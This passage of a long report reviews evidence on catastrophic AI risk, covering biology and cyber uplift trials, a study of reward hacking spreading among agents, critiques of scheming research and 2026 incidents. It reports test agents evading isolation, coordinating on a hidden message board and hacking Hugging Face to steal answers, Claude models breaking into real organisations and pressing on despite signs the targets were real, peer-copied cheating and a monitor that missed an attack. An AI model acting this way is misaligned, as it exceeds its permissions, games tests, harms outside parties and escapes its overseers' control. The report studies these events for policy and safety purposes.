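Researchers can test some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe, though not the catastrophe itself. They can give beginners an AI model and see how far they get with laboratory work, have a model attack a simulated company network, or watch what a group of AI agents does when cheating would benefit them. Most of the good studies date from 2025 and 2026, so Newsom and Lofgren had little of this evidence when they asked for it in 2024.

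### Biology on paper

For biological weapons, researchers mostly try to measure *uplift*, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a dangerous task. Even a model that answers virology questions well provides no uplift if beginners do equally well with a search engine.

Models know a lot of virology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. But the first uplift studies were reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams did not do significantly better with a model and the web than with the web alone, and an OpenAI trial with 100 people that found at most a mild effect from GPT-4. By 2025 Anthropic had measured an uplift of about 2.5 times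 for Claude Opus 4, but company trials of this kind had very few participants.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 biology novices and gave them hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, lies entirely above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but the problems were so hard that they beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

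The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The study also has weaknesses. Ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, not a random one, and all participants knew whether they had AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

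### Biology in the laboratory

Writing a good procedure is very different from carrying it out. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that the trial randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

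Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

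The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the organisers expected. They had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results suggest some benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the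 main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

The models' good exam results led to so little in the laboratory partly because experts write the exam questions and include the relevant details and the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or whether the model's answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to copy from a video than from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

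Another reason is that a long procedure fails if any step fails, whereas an exam question needs only one right answer. A beginner with one attempt at a ten-step procedure and an 80% chance of getting each step right has about an 11% chance of completing it. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance of completing the procedure rises to about 35%. Beginners' success rate could therefore rise suddenly once models give reliable help at every step.

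The models of 2025 did not give reliable help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing suitable materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having passed this step, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and up to 41% of those 29 succeeded. They may have been the most able people in the group, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other AI users.

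This reanalysis came from RAND and SecureBio, a group that works to prevent biological disasters. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. However, Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and starting to design trials for experts, who may be more dangerous with AI than beginners are. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

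In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and practised forecasters to predict what share of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The median answer was 27%, about five times too high, and the virologists' median was 40%. Specialists' predictions are a large part of the case for laws about biological weapons, and in this study those predictions were too alarming.

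Before the result, the same people estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards they lowered the estimate to 0.2%, but they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. In the break-even calculation, an extra 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion a year, so a law costing $500 million a year would be worth passing if it removed at least an eighth of the added risk. A legislator could reasonably distrust the 0.7% because the same group had just been so wrong, but the calculation shows that the next trial could affect whether such a law is worth passing.

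### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because software on an imitation network behaves much as it does on a real one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small or uncertain to be statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices seemed to gain most. On the easiest attack, AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical skills. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused by a model, which slowed them down.

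A trial like this measures how much a model helps a person, which matters much less if the model can carry out the attack alone. AISI tests for this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps to reach its target. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that models got steadily further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

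In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded without human help in every completed run, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public might not be able to get the same results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the year's progress with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that their risks have changed.

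In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then beat even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one, so legislatures may have less warning than the earlier estimate suggested.

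These tests are limited as evidence of catastrophic risk. AISI acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is better protected, but it is still a simulation, and breaking into one network is far from causing $1 billion in damage. Even so, the evidence that models can do what people fear is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Models have carried out whole cyberattacks by themselves, while the best trial in biology found that the models of 2025 gave beginners little help.

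### Cheating among AI agents

A model that can do harm when asked poses a risk of misuse. Loss of control also requires the model to act in ways nobody wants. In tests, models have sometimes acted against their developers' instructions, and AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber exercise in July 2026.

Cheating is a much milder form of misbehaviour, and it is common enough to study statistically. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, preregistered the experiments, recording the plans in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty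 test. Correct code failed the test, and an agent could pass only by writing code that its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

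Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

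Most safety tests examine one model at a time, and Vaid argues that they miss misbehaviour that spreads through a group of models. This matters in practice for the frontier laws, which let developers decide how to test. It also bears on Amodei's worry about swarms of agents, although cheating on a programming test falls far short of hijacking the internet.

The effect had limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents often reduced cheating sharply. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. AI agents therefore do not inevitably cheat, though 0 out of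 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

Some of the agents may have misunderstood what Vaid wanted. The instructions for teams said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and an agent could have taken this as permission to cheat. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 did when it was removed from the instructions for a team. Misunderstanding is less sinister than deception, but a company running thousands of agents would still have reason to worry if one careless sentence could override an explicit rule.

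### Lessons from a chimp

The most thorough criticism of experiments on how models behave is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI. It compares studies of "scheming", in which a model allegedly pursues its own aims in secret, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers grew fond of their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs, and announced that apes could use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimp called Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded everything that Nim and the trainers did, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

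Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has repeated several of these mistakes. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one story, GPT-4 hired a freelance worker online and lied to them, but people who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. Other studies lack an adequate control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and found that it gave more of them than a model they had told to answer correctly. They warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result may show only that models follow instructions.

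The scenarios are also often contrived. In a widely reported experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after researchers had put it under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They also object to describing models in human terms. One paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although a model can play any number of characters and may have no settled identity behind them. Playing a harmful character convincingly does not show that a model is likely to cause harm outside that role.

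These objections do not apply equally to all the evidence. Vaid's experiments have control groups, count every outcome, and use a broken test instead of a sinister story. Vaid also defines "cheating" by the code an agent submits, so nobody has to decide what the agent intended. The results from the AISI ranges are largely unaffected too, because whether a model broke into a network does not depend on the words used to describe it. The objections most weaken claims that models already have hidden goals of their own, which the more frightening forecasts depend on. Summerfield and colleagues add that they take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and want better methods for that reason.

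Researchers who stage contrived scenarios often reply that they want to show that a behaviour is possible, not that it is common. This is a reasonable aim. Crash tests are useful even though drivers rarely drive into walls on purpose. Rare behaviour is also hard to find any other way. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it, but it will happen about 100 times a day at a company that runs the model a million times a day.

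A test can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour only if the scenario leaves the model a real choice. If the researchers have practically told it what to do, the result shows only that it can follow cues. Even a sound proof that the behaviour can occur doesn't show how often it occurs, so it supports a duty to look for the behaviour much better than it supports a ban on the model.

### The International AI Safety Report

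Governments asked for a regular international review of this evidence after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. It recommends no policies but aims to help governments with the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan one of the senior advisers, so the contributors do not all expect catastrophe, though they do not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

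Bengio and colleagues conclude that some AI risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe".

| Risk | Conclusion in February 2026 | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, fraud, blackmail and faked intimate images | Criminals are already using AI for these | Well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is |
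| Manipulation | AI-generated content can be as effective as content that people write | Comes from experiments |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI to help with real attacks | Growing, and based on analyses by AI companies |
| Biological weapons | Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 | Tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Undetected dangerous abilities, including those relevant to loss of control | Models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them | Observed in tests; the resulting danger is a possibility |

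When a company says it cannot rule out that its model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, it does not mean that it has found such help. The Active Site trial, published the same month, found little. Adding safeguards under that uncertainty was a precaution of the kind that weaker versions of the precautionary principle recommend.

The cyber findings have become outdated fastest. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, no model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network. Ten months later, two models had completed a much harder simulation. Bengio and colleagues had warned that AI progress by 2030 might stall, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically, and in cyber it has so far sped up.

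The last row of the table weakens evidence used by both sides. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. But a model that recognises a far-fetched story as a test may also be playing along when it behaves badly. Tests of ability are less affected. A model might hide what it can do, but breaking into a well-protected network shows real ability, provided the testers have checked that the model did not cheat.

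## What incidents show

In 2026, AI agents got into the systems of real organisations during several cyber tests run by companies. Until then, people who dismissed loss of control as science fiction could say it had happened only in experiments and stories. A day after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models had done it to cheat on a test by stealing the answers.

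### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, so it had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

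OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, set up a message board and divided up the work. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. From July 11 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that they had also used four accounts on other online services. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

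Most of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents in Vaid's experiments also copied misbehaviour from their teammates.

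In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff closed some of the gaps. The people leading that response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and went to the police. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first signs, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

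OpenAI concluded that its existing system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. This was an ordinary lapse, and a safety framework that covered internal testing could have required the monitoring.

OpenAI has since locked away the model mainly responsible, and it now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

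### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs of its own on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement had not noticed the intrusions.

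In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
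| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

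Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its later assessment, Anthropic blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also suspects that the research model stopped partly by luck, since it usually kept attacking when researchers replayed the episode.

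Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the test, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. The incidents therefore do not support claims that models secretly pursue their own aims, which Summerfield and colleagues had questioned. But a model that will do almost anything to finish a task can cause damage without a secret aim.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, as well as rules for outside testers, who must now check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each problem can be solved, and tell the model what is off limits. Newer models behave better, though still not well. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something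 severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Other cases, and deliberate misuse

A few smaller cases preceded the July disclosures. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that in March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. In April, a Mythos model under test emailed Sam Bowman, who works on model safety at Anthropic, to tell him it was on the internet. A Mythos model, Mythos 5, also took the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded on the live internet in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so that case wasn't caused by a connection left open by mistake.

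Deliberate misuse of AI in real cyberattacks is better established than loss of control, though Bengio and colleagues relied on AI companies' analyses for evidence of misuse. Those analyses can show that an attacker used a model but are much less able to show what the attacker would have managed without it. Legislators need that comparison to judge the marginal risk.

Companies can limit misuse by restricting who may use a dangerous model, but this does not always work. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, within days of the model's limited release (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Jungco does not report that the group attacked anyone.

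### How close the incidents came to the legal thresholds

None of the 2026 break-ins came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, and neither published an estimate of the cost. If the Hugging Face hack had cost $10 million, a hypothetical figure, that would be 1% of $1 billion, and SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident. A state official confirmed at a hearing in August that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to Mission Local.

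The hack was much closer in kind to the loss of control that legislators had in mind. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real loss of control, and noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

Sceptics can point to the same facts. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and its chief executive saw no malicious intent. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to practise hacking. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the roughly 17,600 actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them permitted. In a later OpenAI test, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions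 and controls of the public ChatGPT. On this view, companies need to run their tests more carefully.

People mainly disagree about whether small incidents of this kind have the same causes as a large one would. Some of the causes were particular to the tests, such as impossible problems and missing safeguards, and companies can remove them. The recklessness is more worrying because it comes from the models themselves. Anthropic thinks it unlikely to appear in ordinary use, but its tests before release did not reveal how severe it was. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Sceptics are right that the harm was small, but the incidents weaken the claim that developers can reliably predict how a model will behave.

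The lack of a catastrophe so far is also limited evidence of safety. ChatGPT has been available for four years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been 98%. At 2% a year it would have been 92%, and at 20% it would have been 41%. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore evidence against very high estimates of the danger from past models, but it barely helps distinguish a 0.5% annual risk from a 2% one, and a law could be justified at one of those levels and not at the other. It is even weaker evidence about the danger from more capable models.

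### What the record leaves out

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face made the first announcement, and OpenAI then faced pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the hack at a media round table on July 23. The full technical report took another month. Anthropic might never have found its own incidents if OpenAI had kept quiet, and it urged other labs to do similar reviews. A company that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

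Mandatory reporting has not yet filled this gap. The public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a summary only in 2027. No incident reports under the EU rules appear to be public yet. A developer's duty under SB 53 also begins only when it discovers an incident, so the law would be stronger if it required developers to search their test records.

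Incident counts are also hard to turn into rates. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%, but most of those runs probably gave the model no comparable opportunity to attack a real system. When researchers recreated the opportunity, the figure for Mythos 5 was about 80%. Neither number measures the risk from a model in normal use. Estimating that risk would require knowing how often models meet such opportunities outside tests, and no published source gives this figure.

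Companies also have an interest in how people interpret an incident. A company facing a lawsuit may want a break-in to look like a configuration error, while one seeking regulation, or attention for its products, may want it to look like a warning about powerful AI. In its July account, Anthropic stressed that its incidents were different from OpenAI's and that its newest model had stopped by itself. Its later account was less flattering about both alignment and the model that stopped, which is a reason to trust it more. But Anthropic also cites the incidents to support its own proposal to slow AI development.

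Public databases can preserve a company's first account of an incident even after the company revises it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, an explanation Anthropic now considers incomplete. Independent investigators can help check companies' accounts. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, have published their own report on the OpenAI models, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks. Both companies agreed to these investigations, which no law required.

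### What employees told Axios

In November, employees described dangers that no incident report had covered. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said many staff no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

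The two dozen sources may have seen the tests, so their testimony deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it cannot establish how many employees share the fear, and "hard to control" could describe anything from frequent cheating to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. An outside evaluator with access to the models could find out which.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that this restriction would not make a model safe. The summer's incidents support that view, since the models did all their damage during tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

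### The European Commission and the research exemption

The Commission can demand more information than the companies choose to publish. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, so it sent them formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

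On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI has a fairly good argument for the exemption, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype the company never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, and the attack harmed an outside company.

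If the exemption covers these cases, the Commission could regulate a model on the market but not a more capable one being tested with its safeguards off. Most of the known break-ins occurred during tests of that kind. A narrow exemption would have a drawback too, because companies might test less for dangerous abilities if every test exposed them to fines. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the laboratory.

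## What experts and the public expect

No one can determine the probability of an AI catastrophe from tests or incidents, so people on both sides cite estimates. Supporters of catastrophe laws often point out that many AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Opponents answer that these estimates are still guesses, however many people make them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its 2024 round, published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports the same figure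 and adds that 72% wanted safety research prioritized more highly.

Alexander also notes that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which partly answers Karpf's complaint about a close community of insiders. But expertise in building AI does not make these researchers experts in predicting its effects on humanity.

The answers depend on the wording. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares four versions of the question. Three had a median answer of 5%, while the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, had a median of 10%. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely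 than extinction by AI in general. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to believe in.

Whether the 2024 result shows growing alarm therefore depends on which version of the question it comes from. "More than half" is about the same as 51.4%, but it is a clear rise from a version whose median answer was 5%.

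The estimate also depends on which average is used. For the general question in 2023, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A supporter who quotes 16% and a sceptic who quotes 5% may be citing the same 1,321 people. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is the better figure for a legislator who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right.

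AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a response rate of only 15% among the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and people with that view were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their share among those invited would be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would be a quarter. A bias that large seems unlikely in a survey about AI progress in general, and even a quarter of the field would be a lot of people.

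Self-selection can be far stronger when the topic attracts the respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure from 2023. The gap also reflects slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

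Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object that the preoccupation with extinction distracts from present harms. That claim, which researchers have tested in experiments, has no bearing on whether the estimates are right.

The insiders who spoke out in September 2026 gave higher numbers than the typical survey respondent, but they were not all estimating the same thing, so averaging their statements would not make sense. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next ten years. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists two more in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul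 Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 specialists and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but after months of argument the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

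The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event did happen, experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance of it coming by 2035.

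The superforecasters had been far less worried than the specialists about extinction, but they were slightly more worried than the experts about a serious accident or attack. The panels and the years differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether a bad event would grow into a global one. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened.

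The 62% forecast is weaker support for frontier laws than it seems. The panel most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. SB 53 covers only catastrophes that involve certain weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control. If a badly designed AI tool caused a rail crash that killed 60 people, the crash would fulfill the forecast, but SB 53 would probably not apply.

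The estimates were much lower for a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and they depended on the speed of progress. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the faster scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI.

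*Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier survey in which the panel put the likelihood of the fast scenario at 23% and the slow one at 28%. These figures deserve some caution because one reader who checked the underlying report thought the organisers had misreported the panel's answers.

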